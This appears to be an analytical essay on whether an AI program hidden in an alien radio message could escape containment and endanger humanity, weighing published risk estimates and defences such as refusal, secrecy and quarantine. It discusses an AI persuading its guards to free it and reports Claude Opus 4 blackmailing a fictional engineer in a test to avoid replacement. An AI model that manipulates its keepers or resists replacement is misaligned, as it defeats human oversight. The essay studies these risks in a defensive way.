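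They also say that, according to current research, even well-designed boxes are "useless". One of the papers they cite for this makes a weaker claim. In it, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an AI confined to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one, but would still be potentially dangerous.

To persuade a guard, the AI would have to know something about the guard. At first it would know nothing about humans, medicine or the guard's family, and its keepers would control what it learned. They could make manipulation much harder by telling it very little and by allowing only answers that a machine could check, such as mathematical proofs. These limits would also make the AI much less useful, and people would have to tell it more about themselves to get more help from it.

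Cooper compares the imprisoned AI to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which tried to avoid being replaced in a test by blackmailing a fictional engineer over a supposed affair. The example shows that an AI can find and use personal leverage, but not how often real guards would give in, because the engineer didn't exist. Garrett told Cooper that people might be able to study a download with no outside network connections, but that there would probably always be a risk of somebody connecting it to an outside network.

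### Does a small chance of escape become a certainty?

Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has any chance of escaping in a given period, it will eventually escape. The calculation is the same as for independent groups that might each run the program, with years in place of groups. Over unlimited time, the chance of an escape approaches 100%, but in any real experiment it depends on how large the yearly chance is and how long the experiment lasts.

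| Chance of escape each year | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

If the risk of losing control of the AI were 0.1% a year, its keepers could run it for ten years with about a 1% chance of losing control. The chance would take 693 years to reach 50%. If they ended the experiment and destroyed the machine after ten years, they would avoid the risk from later years.

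The argument also requires that the yearly chance of escape doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year as the keepers improved their methods, the total chance could never exceed 0.2%, even if the experiment lasted for ever. The yearly chance could also rise, because the AI would learn more about its keepers over time and the keepers might grow careless. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance for an alien AI would be closer to 0.1% or 10%. Hippke and Learned have shown that isolation can't be perfect, but their conclusion that escape is inevitable holds only if the experiment never ends.

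Even a short experiment would not remove the danger if other people had the message, and Hippke and Learned accept that containment is impossible once amateurs can receive it. Whether an isolated computer could contain the program is a separate question from what a quarantine policy could achieve.

### What Hippke and Learned recommend

Hippke and Learned write in their abstract that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". Anyone who will accept no risk has to destroy the message, since nobody can make it completely safe. But Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

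Hippke told Universe Today that a message was "overwhelmingly likely" to be positive, and asked whether people would accept a 1% chance of death for a 99% chance of curing every disease. The percentages were an illustration, and his paper with Learned does not calculate the risk. The paper's practical advice is about messages from Earth, which Hippke and Learned want to contain plain text, images or music in a simple format, and no code.

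Much of the press coverage left out the recommendation to read the message. IBTimes UK's *Can Earth be hacked by aliens* reported that scientists wanted complex messages destroyed. Digital Trends' *A word to the wise* concluded that humans shouldn't translate any code from space. SpaceDaily's *Astrophysicists Warn Us Against Opening Malicious E.T. Messages* (2018), which came from the Russian agency Sputnik, claimed a "high chance" of messages carrying hazardous content. But the paper suggests that the probability of meeting malicious aliens first might be very low.

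Other outlets included the recommendation, usually near the end. The Independent's *Messages received from aliens could ruin life on Earth, scientists warn* eventually reported that people should probably open the message, and Wilkins quoted the recommendation in full in *Alien A.I. Text Messages are the Ultimate Pandora's Box, Say Scientists*. The academic paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the lines about destroying messages and about quarantine being insufficient, but its discussion of SETI doesn't mention that Hippke and Learned favour reading messages.

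Cosmos' *Don't open ET communications, researchers say* called the recommendation a "remarkable volte-face". But it is consistent to believe that something can't be made perfectly safe and is still worth doing, as people do when they have surgery. The argument's weakness is the basis for its low estimate of risk. If the AI would eventually escape from any prison, as the paper argues, containment can't keep the risk small. The estimate has to rest on the belief that most senders are friendly, and Learned himself sees no compelling reason to assume benevolence.

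Hippke and Learned also don't say whether their recommendation to read an incoming message includes running an AI found inside it. By their own account, printing a picture or reading a plain text carries little technical risk, while running the galactic library is the danger their prison was meant to contain.

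## How likely is it that a harmful message reaches us?

Hippke and Learned call the risk very small but don't calculate it. Turchin estimates it at about 1% this century, and Matthew Barnett estimates it at 0.1% to 0.2% over the next thousand years. Both estimates come from multiplying guesses together, so the reasons for the guesses are more useful than the totals.

Turchin's best-known argument is about what share of alien messages would be harmful. Even a high share would matter little if no message ever reached us. How likely a message is to reach us depends on how many civilisations there are, how fast they spread, and whether astronomers should have noticed them already.

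### Would harmful messages outnumber honest ones?

Turchin calculates that a civilisation taken over by an alien AI would send about ten million times as many signals as one that had not been. Humanity, he says, spends less than a million dollars on sending messages to aliens (METI), or about one hundred-millionth of its resources, and he doubts that more advanced civilisations would spend a much larger share. But an alien AI would exist to spread its message, so he expects it to put a large part of its civilisation's resources into transmission, as living things do with reproduction. His calculation implies a share of roughly a tenth.

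If the galaxy contained ten million healthy civilisations and one converted civilisation, the converted one would send as much as all the others combined. A signal found by astronomers would then have a 50% chance of being the self-copying message. In general, if a converted civilisation sends R times as much as a healthy one, and there are H healthy civilisations for each converted one, converted civilisations send R/(R + H) of all signals.

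This share depends on the assumption that healthy civilisations care about METI as little as humans do. But humans have barely started transmitting, and many object to doing it at all. A civilisation that had decided in favour of METI might spend a fraction of its resources on it 10,000 times larger than humans do. The converted civilisation's advantage would then drop from a factor of ten million to a factor of 1,000.

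| Share of resources a healthy civilisation spends on sending | Converted civilisation's advantage | Chance that a signal is from the converted civilisation, with ten million healthy ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

Turchin's ratio has changed too. In the forum version, he gave an advantage of one million because he started from the tens of millions of dollars that humans spend on SETI. Spending on METI is the better comparison, since listeners don't add any signals, but neither budget is much evidence of what aliens would do.

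Turchin's calculation may understate one advantage of a powerful transmitter. A transmitter with 100 times the power is detectable from ten times as far away. In a flat disc of stars like the Milky Way, its signal can then reach roughly 100 times as many stars, so its chance of being heard is proportional to its power, as Turchin assumes. But galaxies lie in every direction, so among them the signal covers 1,000 times the volume. The converted civilisation's advantage would therefore be larger between galaxies, where Turchin thinks a SETI-attack works best.

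The other number in the calculation is how many converted civilisations there are. Turchin argues that the process needs to start only once, because each converted civilisation converts others. But the chain keeps growing only if each one converts more than one other on average. If the average is two, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, but if it is one half, the chain adds only one more civilisation on average before it dies out.

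Turchin thinks a harmful message has had time to pass through many civilisations. If civilisations are typically 100 million light-years apart and the first appeared 5 billion years ago, the message could have been passed on 50 times. But each time, it would need to reach a civilisation that has radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own to detect the trap. He thinks this stage may last only a few decades, so a transmitter might have to run for a very long time before a suitable civilisation appeared.

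He also points out that these young civilisations must be common but rarely become attackers. Otherwise some attacker would be close enough to travel to its victims and wouldn't need a message. He thinks the most plausible reason so few become attackers is that most go extinct first. The selection argument therefore works only if civilisations keep appearing and usually go extinct young, and nobody knows whether they do.

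### Would kind messages spread just as well?

Selection favours messages that get copied, whether or not they do harm. Suppose a friendly AI cured its hosts' diseases, protected them from disasters and persuaded them to spend a tenth of their resources on sending it to others. It would have the same ten-million-fold advantage over an ordinary civilisation as a hostile AI would. The calculation therefore shows at most that self-copying messages should outnumber other messages, not that most self-copying messages are harmful.

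In the forum version, Turchin imagines a "good" attack that leaves humanity alone and builds its transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto. He expects few such attacks, because the strongest transmitter would need all the matter and energy of the solar system, and because the spared civilization might later build its own AI and destroy the transmitter. He estimates an 80% chance that a fully successful SETI-attack would kill everyone.

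Small advantages add up over many generations. If a harmful message produced 10% more copies per generation than one that spared its hosts, it would be about 117 times as common after 50 generations. But an AI might lose very little by sparing its hosts. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, although it contains about half the rock in the four inner planets. Living hosts could also help maintain and defend a transmitter they approved of. It isn't clear which kind of message would have the advantage, so Turchin's 80% is a guess.

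Civilisations could also send friendly messages deliberately. A reader of *Could a single alien message destroy us* suggested that these might be quite common, because if humans could commit to sending only friendly messages, they could infer that many civilisations in the same position had done the same. The reader wasn't sure the commitment would be worth making. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans broadcast a warning while they still control their transmitters. If the warning included a request to pass it on, it too would be a self-copying message, and it wouldn't need a program. It would probably be fainter than a hostile AI's message, because the receivers who rebroadcast it would have other uses for their money.

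### Would the senders arrive before their message mattered?

Barnett begins with a model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues. The paper defines loud aliens, which Hanson also calls "grabby", as civilisations that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens lack at least one of these traits.

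The model tries to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but many stars will shine for trillions of years. If intelligent life depends on a series of unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than humans did. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expansionist civilisations eventually fill the universe, leaving no empty space for new civilisations to evolve in. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early. The model has three parameters: how many unlikely steps there are, how often expansionist civilisations appear, and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four.

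If they are right, expansionist civilisations may already occupy much of the universe, and the first aliens that humans detect will probably belong to one. These aliens are unlikely to arrive in person soon. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) consider civilisations that are a billion light-years apart and spread at half the speed of light. They estimate a two-in-a-million chance that one reaches Earth during a particular 1,000 years. Dividing 1,000 years by the 2-billion-year journey time gives an even lower chance, one in two million. Barnett concludes that people are far more likely to encounter such a civilisation through signals it sent long ago.

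The chance that a harmful message reaches us depends on how far the signals are ahead of the senders. Suppose a civilisation began to spread and to broadcast at the same moment. Its signals fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light. If the civilisation spreads at a fraction f of that speed, it occupies a sphere with f times the radius and f³ times the volume. The rest of the signal sphere, a share of 1 − f³, is an outer shell that the signals have reached but the senders haven't. Only people in this shell can receive the message before the senders arrive.

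The chance that Earth is in a shell depends on the shell's share of the sphere, how much of space the signals have reached, and the fact that nobody has occupied the Earth. Suppose that signal spheres cover 40% of space without overlapping. If the civilisations spread at 0.9 times the speed of light, they occupy 29% of space, and the shells fill another 11%. Humans must be in the unoccupied 71%, so their chance of being in a shell is 11/71, or about 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. It also shows how long after their first signal senders from a billion light-years away would arrive, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

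| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Share of signal sphere not yet occupied | Time between signal and senders | Chance that Earth is in a shell, if signals cover 40% of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 1 billion years | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48.8% | 250 million years | 25% |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 111 million years | 15% |
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 10 million years | 2% |

Barnett gives the share at 0.9 as 28.1%, but this appears to be a misprint, since 1 − 0.729 is 0.271.

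Fast expansion makes it much less likely that Earth is in a shell, the region that a civilisation's signal has reached but the civilisation itself hasn't. Messages can still be useful to the sender, because even if it expands at 0.99 of the speed of light, its signal arrives 10 million years before it does. That is long enough for many young civilisations to build radio telescopes and find the signal.

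Readers of Turchin's forum version argued about the same point. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently advanced AI would already be spreading at nearly the speed of light, so its probes would be the first sign of it. Turchin replied that probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light would reach only 51% of the volume that a message could, which would make messages about twice as effective. gwern objected that volume is the wrong measure, because a probe can use any planetary system it reaches. A message has no effect on billions of lifeless systems and works on a civilisation only during a short period.

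Gwern's objection is a good reason to send probes, but a civilisation could send both probes and messages. It might still decide against messages, because a signal arriving before the probes would warn any powerful rival that they were coming.

### How fast could a civilisation spread?

The case for speeds close to that of light comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They describe a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. A fixed launcher at home would accelerate it, so it would have to carry fuel only for stopping. Their calculations give three designs:

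- A probe that brakes by nuclear fission could travel at 50% of the speed of light and would weigh 35 tonnes at launch.
- A probe that brakes by nuclear fusion could travel at 80% and would weigh 15 tonnes.
- A probe that brakes with antimatter could travel at 99% and would weigh 5 kilograms.

According to their estimate, six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe.

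The 99% figure depends on antimatter rockets, which Armstrong and Sandberg call the most speculative of the three. A fusion rocket would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes to stop the same 30 grams from that speed. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. They admit that it is much easier to show that physics allows a machine than to show that anyone could build it. But they leave out methods that might do better, such as braking against a galaxy's magnetic field.

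Barnett considers fast expansion the strongest argument that SETI is safe, but he isn't fully convinced. He cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote in 2018 that nobody could be more than 90% confident of speeds above 0.9 times the speed of light, because people don't understand physics and cosmology well enough.

Even a little doubt about how fast civilisations spread makes a large difference to the unoccupied share of a signal sphere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they spread at 0.99 of the speed of light and a 10% chance that they spread at 0.5. The unoccupied share is then 11% on average, nearly four times the 3% it would be if the speed were certainly 0.99. About three-quarters of the 11% comes from the unlikely slow case.

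### Wouldn't astronomers have noticed by now?

Hanson concludes from the lack of visible aliens that expansionist civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. Barnett notes that, on Hanson's model, the regions these civilisations occupy should look larger than the full moon. If one expanded slowly, people on Earth would have plenty of time to see its region before the civilisation arrived, whereas faster expansion would give less warning.

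This reasoning assumes that astronomers could tell an occupied region from an empty one. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the difference might be too subtle for anyone to have noticed yet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the apparent absence of civilisations that conspicuously reshape whole galaxies doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Barnett says that his worry depends on rejecting two assumptions, that expansionist civilisations would be visible and that they would spread at close to the speed of light.

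But a civilisation that was hard to see would still have to make its message easy to find. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues that we should already have found a beacon from any determined sender. Ordinary sky surveys find quasars across the universe, and a quasar is only about 100 times as bright as a galaxy. If an advanced civilisation could convert matter into energy, it could build a beacon that the same surveys would detect. Dai isn't certain of this, because dust hides some objects and the surveys may not cover the whole sky. Barnett accepts that expansionist civilisations either aren't near enough to reach Earth with a signal or haven't tried very hard.

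Turchin makes a similar concession. If self-copying messages had competed for billions of years, the strongest signals would have spread the most, and astronomers might see many of them coming from different directions. He says that astronomers do not see this.

### What have recent searches ruled out?

Astronomers usually express the limits of their searches as the power a transmitter would need to be detected if it sent equally in every direction. By that measure, the Arecibo radar had a power of about 20 trillion watts, because its dish concentrated a much weaker output into a narrow beam. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) summarises earlier radio searches, which suggest that fewer than 0.1% of star systems within about 160 light-years have a transmitter above roughly 10 trillion watts. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby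 Main-sequence Stars* (2026) gives a similar power limit for 1,327 targets that the Breakthrough Listen project observed.

These limits cover only transmitters that run continuously and send either in all directions or towards Earth. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describes a search with the Allen Telescope Array in California that could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's only out to a distance of 32 to 79 light-years. Turchin thinks a SETI-attack from so close is unlikely, so failing to find transmitters among the nearest stars is only weak evidence against such an attack.

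Searches that reach further can detect only stronger transmitters. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) used China's 500-metre FAST telescope to search several hundred thousand stars in five clusters, 13,000 to 21,000 light-years away. It found no persistent beacons above about 10¹⁶ watts, several hundred times Arecibo's level. The same telescope spent about four hours on the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS as it passed through the solar system. Because the object was so close, *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) could set a limit on transmitter power of about three-thousandths of a watt.

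The most relevant recent search for a self-copying message looked at the whole visible sky at once. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes low-frequency radio observations from California that could detect a transmitter of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts from 33 light-years away, or one of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ watts from 3,260 light-years. Searches of individual stars are more sensitive, but Turchin's converted civilisation uses a tenth of its resources for sending. If it put a tenth of the output of a star like the Sun into a narrowband signal sent in all directions, then by the inverse-square law this search could have detected it from about 18 million light-years away, far beyond the edge of the Milky Way. From 100 million light-years, the distance Turchin suggests between civilisations, the signal would need the output of about three Suns, and a civilisation that controlled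 a whole galaxy would have the output of billions.

The observations covered limited frequencies for a short time, so they can't rule out such a transmitter, but they do make a galaxy full of AIs broadcasting as powerfully as they can less plausible. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* mentions 143,000 other galaxies that show no apparent artificial radio signal.

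A sender might also use a star as its beacon. In 2008 Learned and colleagues suggested that a civilisation could send a message by making a pulsating star brighten slightly early on some cycles. *Listening to the Standard Candles* (Guillochon, 2026) checked 77,596 pulsating stars for such patterns and found no beacon. Guillochon points out that this result rules out only beacons, since a perfectly compressed message would look like noise in all his tests. But a SETI-attack has to attract strangers who don't know where to look, so a message that looks like noise would usually fail.

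The more likely astronomers were to have noticed a sender by now, the more the silence should lower our estimate that one exists. Suppose there was originally a 10% chance that a determined sender's signals were reaching Earth. If astronomers had a 95% chance of noticing such signals, the silence reduces the 10% to about 0.6%. If they had only a 50% chance, the silence reduces it to about 5%.

### Could the message be meant only for civilisations like ours?

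Barnett suggests that we may not have detected a message yet because a sender might design it so that only civilisations at a certain level of technology could detect it. Karl Jansky identified the first radio waves from space in the early 1930s, when computers were extremely primitive. If a message containing an AI had arrived then, people would have had decades to study it and agree on what to do before anyone could run the program. A message that arrived today might be on the internet within days. So a sender who wanted the program to run would prefer to stay hidden until its victims had powerful computers.

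Barnett acknowledges that this explanation may look like an excuse to keep the theory alive, and he agrees that it is hard to believe. But it has some independent support, because the sender would have a reason to hide whether or not humans had found anything. The sender could plausibly do so by spreading a signal thinly over many frequencies, so that only receivers with fast computers could pick it out of the noise.

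Hiding a signal by making it faint would be harder. A signal that was just too weak for 1930s equipment at one distance would be four times as strong at half the distance, so if it were broadcast to many nearby stars, some civilizations would detect it too early and others never would. The problem almost disappears between galaxies. Everyone in the Milky Way is at nearly the same distance from a sender 100 million light-years away, so the signal's strength would vary by only about 0.2% across the galaxy.

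The bigger difficulty is that Barnett's explanation doesn't fit well with Turchin's selection argument. Turchin expects the loudest messages to spread best, while Barnett's explanation requires quiet ones to spread better. Both could be right only if messages found too early usually fail, which would make loudness a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that they do. People in the 1930s, for example, might have treated an alien computer design as a reason to build computers sooner, much as the government does in *A for Andromeda*.

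The explanation also has to be testable. Humans already have large telescopes and powerful computers, so if the sender is waiting for civilisations with both, a message should turn up fairly soon as searches improve. Each better search that finds nothing should make the explanation less likely. If its supporters responded by raising the required level of technology every time, the explanation would become ad hoc.

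Hidden messages could still raise the risk a little. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance of a determined sender, which astronomers had a 95% chance of noticing. If one such sender in ten hides its message from less advanced civilisations, finding no message reduces the 10% to 1.6%, instead of 0.6%.

### What numbers have people put on the risk?

Barnett thinks there is roughly a 99% chance that at least one of the arguments against the danger makes the risk minimal. If none of them does, he thinks there is perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years. Multiplying the remaining 1% by 10% to 20% gives an overall chance of 0.1% to 0.2%. He calls the estimate "highly non-robust", and lowering the 99% to 98% would double it.

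| Chance that no argument removes the risk | Total, if the risk is then 10% | Total, if the risk is then 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1% (Barnett's figure) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

People are bad at telling a 99% chance from a 95% or 99.9% chance when they have no track record to check against, yet the total differs fifty-fold between 95% and 99.9%. Barnett doesn't give a separate probability for each argument. If there were three independent arguments, each would need only about a 78% chance of being right to give a 99% chance that at least one was. But the arguments aren't independent. Those about fast expansion and visible civilisations both assume that people can predict what a vastly more advanced society would do, and a mistake about that could undermine both. This is a reason to think the arguments are more likely to all fail than they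 would be if they were independent.

Turchin's estimate, from the forum version, multiplies six probabilities:

- There is a 10% chance that other civilisations exist close enough to communicate with.
- There is a 90% chance that a self-improving AI is possible and small enough to send.
- There is a 50% chance that civilisations able to carry out a SETI-attack exist where their signals could have reached Earth.
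- There is a 50% chance that humans find the message while they are vulnerable to it.
- There is a 90% chance that the attack then succeeds.
- There is an 80% chance that a successful attack kills everyone.

The product is 1.62%, which Turchin rounds to about 1% for this century and considers accurate to within a factor of ten. If Barnett's risk is spread evenly over his 1,000-year period, it comes to 0.01% to 0.02% per century, so Turchin's figure is about 100 times as high.

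Several of Turchin's numbers look too high. In the same essay, he says that humans are probably alone in the visible universe and suggests that no more than one star in 10³⁰ produces intelligent life. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe has about 5 × 10²² stars, so Turchin's figure implies that the expected number of other civilisations is at most about one in 20 million. His 10% must therefore mostly reflect the chance that he is wrong about this, which is sensible to allow for but very hard to measure.

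His 50% chance of finding the message is also doubtful. He chose 50% because he thinks humans are probably typical victims, and an attack that typical victims never noticed wouldn't work. But he expects humans to be vulnerable for only about 20 years, until they have an AI that can stop anyone from running alien programs, and he thought that AI might exist around 2030. Most of that period has now passed without a message. If a fifth of it remains, the 50% should fall to about 10%, and the total to about 0.3%. Counting the silence as evidence that there is no sender would lower the total further.

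Turchin is more cautious in the 2018 paper than in his earlier work. He gives two sets of conditions that would favour a SETI-attack. In one, many civilisations share a galaxy, cannot travel between stars, and use AI that is better than humans but not superintelligent. In the other, galaxy-sized civilisations are about 100 million light-years apart, have powerful AI, and travel at a tenth to half the speed of light. He considers neither very probable and says the risk "may be regarded as minor", although an attack could cause human extinction.

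In the same year, Turchin and Denkenberger listed a SETI-attack among the biggest risks connected with aliens. The risk can still be small, because they compare it with threats such as an invasion by spaceships, which they consider minuscule. *Could a single alien message destroy us*, a video script that uses Hanson's model, also says the probability of extinction from such a message is small.

Shostak and Garrett haven't published figures. Shostak told Turchin that the risk wasn't serious, while Garrett told Cooper that the concern was legitimate. Their disagreement may be about how much attention a very small chance of extinction deserves, so both could accept a figure like Barnett's. Cooper compares SETI to crossing a road, which isn't dangerous for a careful person but carries a small risk from reckless drivers. People can estimate that risk from accident records, but there are no records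 of alien messages.

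## What defences are there, and would refusing to build work?

The simplest defence is not to run the program. Turchin proposes adding two rules to the Declaration of Principles: nobody should follow instructions in a message from space, and nobody should run a program or build a device that such a message describes. Scientists could still record and decipher the signal and try to learn about its senders.

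A program that nobody runs can't do anything, so refusal works equally well whether the senders are hostile, careless or no longer alive. This is a big advantage because people probably couldn't find out which of these they were dealing with. The rule about devices also covers traps such as the plutonium energy source in Turchin's example. Refusal doesn't protect against a message that harms people through its meaning, for instance by causing panic, but such a message is much less likely to kill everyone.

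### What exactly would people refuse to do?

Turchin's rule needs a clearer boundary. Taken literally, it forbids decompressing a photograph with the method supplied in the message, because that method is a program. It also forbids much of the decoding of a message like CosmicOS, whose readers learn its language partly by running examples. A workable rule would probably allow short programs whose behaviour people could predict by reading them, and forbid programs that learn or are too large to check.

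Receivers might lose little by following such a rule if the senders were honest. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that a well-meaning civilisation would understand why strangers can't trust a huge, obscure program, so its messages should be fairly simple. This is a guess about alien psychology, but it gives receivers a reason to be more suspicious of a message the more code it asks them to run.

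The rule would also have to cover AI systems that help with the decoding. An AI agent told to find out what a passage means might run it as a test before any person had decided to.

In comments published by Gizmodo, the SETI researcher Siemion said that humanity might feel comfortable using alien technology after perhaps many thousands of years of contact. For anyone alive today, waiting that long amounts to refusing to build. If the senders were 1,600 light-years away, a single question and answer would take 3,200 years.

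### Why nearly everyone would have to comply

Refusing to build the AI fails as soon as one capable group builds it anyway. How many groups could do so depends largely on whether the signal repeats. Hippke and Learned think people might be able to contain a message that arrived only once and in one place, but not one that keeps arriving. If the signal repeats, anyone who missed the first transmission, or whose government confiscated their copy, can record a later one.

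Even if 99% of 10,000 groups obeyed a rule against running the program, the other 100 might still run it. Rules mostly restrain people who were already cautious, so the groups that ignored this one would tend to be those keenest to run the program. The rule could therefore reduce the risk by much less than 99%.

Compliance is more realistic if the program needs a large data centre. Governments could monitor a limited number of sites, though not every laptop, and make the sites' owners legally responsible for what runs there. National laws could also bind companies, which the astronomers' voluntary rules don't, but they would not stop a group in another country. An article in Anthropology News describes both SETI and METI as unregulated, and raises the question of whether some forms of them should be illegal and whether the United States should legislate before there is a treaty.

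Even incomplete refusal can help by delaying the first attempt. A ten-year delay would give people time to study the message, agree on laws and improve their defences. But refusal can't provide permanent safety by itself, because recordings of the message last and the signal may continue.

### Could astronomers keep the message secret?

Turchin would support refusal with secrecy, so that fewer people would have the program and need to refuse it. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from. They would not publish the full content, give it to other institutions or store it on an internet-connected computer. He wants to keep the location secret because anyone who knew it and the frequency might be able to record a strong signal with a private dish one to three metres across. He thinks even the fact of the detection is dangerous to reveal,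 and compares it to the atomic bomb, where the most important secret was that a bomb was possible.

The signal would be hard to keep secret because other observatories need its position and frequency to confirm it, so more people have to be told before anyone is sure it is real.

Secrecy would also be hard to keep in the attack Turchin describes, which begins with a beacon that ordinary astronomers can see. He gives the example of KIC 8462852, a star whose light dimmed in strange patterns. Researchers checked it for radio signals after its odd behaviour had become widely known, so the location of any message they found would already have been public. Turchin acknowledges that disclosure rules work poorly for a possible beacon that nobody has yet shown to be artificial.

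Publishing the harmless parts and withholding the program would be a compromise, but it would last only as long as the signal's location stayed secret. Secrecy also leaves the decision whether to build to the few people who hold the program. If the message offered power over everyone else, twenty trustees with the only copies would be as tempted as anyone, and nobody outside the group would know enough to object.

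### Could governments block the signal?

Turchin suggests that if a dangerous message had already been found, there could be an international agreement not to record it again. The agreement would ban people from publishing the message or owning equipment that could receive it, and a satellite would jam the signal.

A ban on receiving equipment would be very hard to enforce if the signal were strong, because it might have to cover ordinary satellite dishes. It would be much more practical if the signal were so faint that only large observatories could receive it, since those are few and hard to hide.

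Jamming the message would be fairly easy as far as the physics goes, because signals from deep space are so weak. Suppose a sender 100 million light-years away puts a tenth of the Sun's output into a signal that spreads in all directions. The signal from a one-kilowatt transmitter on a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the Earth would be about 20 billion times as strong when it reached the ground. A large dish aimed at the distant source might be a few million times less sensitive to the satellite's signal than to the message, but the interference would still be thousands of times stronger.

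The practical problems with jamming are greater. One satellite can cover less than half of the Earth, so governments would need several. A receiver on the far side of the Moon could still pick up the message, and jamming wouldn't affect recordings that people have already made. It would also disrupt other users of the same frequency.

The worst problem with jamming may be political, because whoever runs the satellites knows exactly what noise they transmit and could in principle subtract it from its own recordings. Jamming might then leave only one government able to receive the message. Other governments would have good reason to suspect this, even if the operator was honest.

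### Would a review before release help?

Barnett considers a ban on SETI unrealistic and suggests instead that experts review a confirmed message before anyone releases it to the public. In a video script based on his work, a committee would debate whether to publish the message or seal it for at least a few decades before another debate.

A review committee that had to judge the sender's intentions might catch very few dangerous messages, because a sender capable of designing an AI that could take over the Earth could presumably also design a message that looked harmless. A simpler test would be to hold back any message that appeared to contain a large program, however friendly the rest of it was. The sender would then have to hide the program's existence, which would make it harder to get people to run it.

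A review can't help much if thousands of others can record the same signal, though it might delay wide access by a few months or years. If the message was benign, people might die during the review from diseases that the withheld information could have cured. The committee would also hold the same power as Turchin's trustees, unless its members came from rival countries and could watch one another.

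### Decontamination, quarantine and destruction

The oldest of these proposals comes from a 2004 paper by Carrigan, which suggested ways to decontaminate SETI signals. According to Cosmos, one was a "prison" in which scientists would analyse a message on a single isolated machine.

Decontamination is a misleading comparison when a message includes a program for people to run. Engineers can sterilise a spacecraft without knowing which microbes are on it, because heat kills the harmless ones too, but removing only the harmful part of a message requires knowing which part that is. Carrigan himself pointed out that a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent isn't clear. Receivers could remove all the code, but that would amount to refusing to build the AI.

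Isolation is a sensible precaution for research. It reduces the chance that somebody spreads the program by accident, and lets scientists study the message without connecting it to anything important. It is much less certain that isolation would contain a superintelligence. Hippke and Learned expect an AI to eventually persuade someone to let it out. Even perfect isolation protects people only from the isolated copy. The Centauri Dreams reader who expected simple messages from kind senders thought a program on an isolated machine posed little direct threat, but that people all over the world would soon run it if the signal was public.

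Destroying the message, which Hippke and Learned recommend only to people who will accept no risk, has the same limitation. It works if there is one recording and the signal never returns. Such a signal would be very hard to confirm, so astronomers would be deleting something few of their colleagues believed was real. If the signal repeats, others can still record it, and deletion mainly removes it from the people cautious enough to delete it. Those people would also lose any chance to find out what the others were about to run.

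### What do the rules in force require?

The Declaration of Principles contains almost none of these restrictions. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the original version in 1989 and replaced it in 2010. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group formed in 2022 prepared the latest revision. The group invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025 and received 30 responses about its content, mostly favourable.

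The International Academy of Astronautics ratified the final text in June 2026. Its press release (2026) lists deepfakes, false rumours and the harassment of scientists among the modern problems that the revision addresses, but not dangerous content in a signal.

Under the Academy's new text, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should have several facilities and organisations check a possible detection with different instruments. They don't have to disclose these efforts until they have confirmed the discovery, but should then promptly and fully inform the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Their peer-reviewed report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". A program in the signal would presumably count as information content, so a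 discoverer who followed the Declaration would publish it.

Astronomers should also share all data relevant to the evidence and store them in at least two places that other scientists can access. Nobody should reply until international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have reached an outcome.

The Declaration has no rule about running received code, following received instructions or building received designs. Its only mentions of code refer to researchers' own analysis software or a code of conduct. It does call for "precautionary protocols" to protect the evidence of a detection. These could in principle include quarantine, but the Declaration doesn't define them, and the rest of the sentence that mentions them is about keeping records safe from tampering.

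The 2010 version, reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, has no such rule either. The table compares both versions with what Turchin wants.

| Subject | 2010 Declaration | 2026 Declaration | Turchin's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | More than one observatory or organisation | Several facilities and organisations, with different instruments | Only a small trusted group knows the location |
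| Sharing data | Data needed to confirm the detection | All data bearing on the evidence | No sharing of the content with other institutions |
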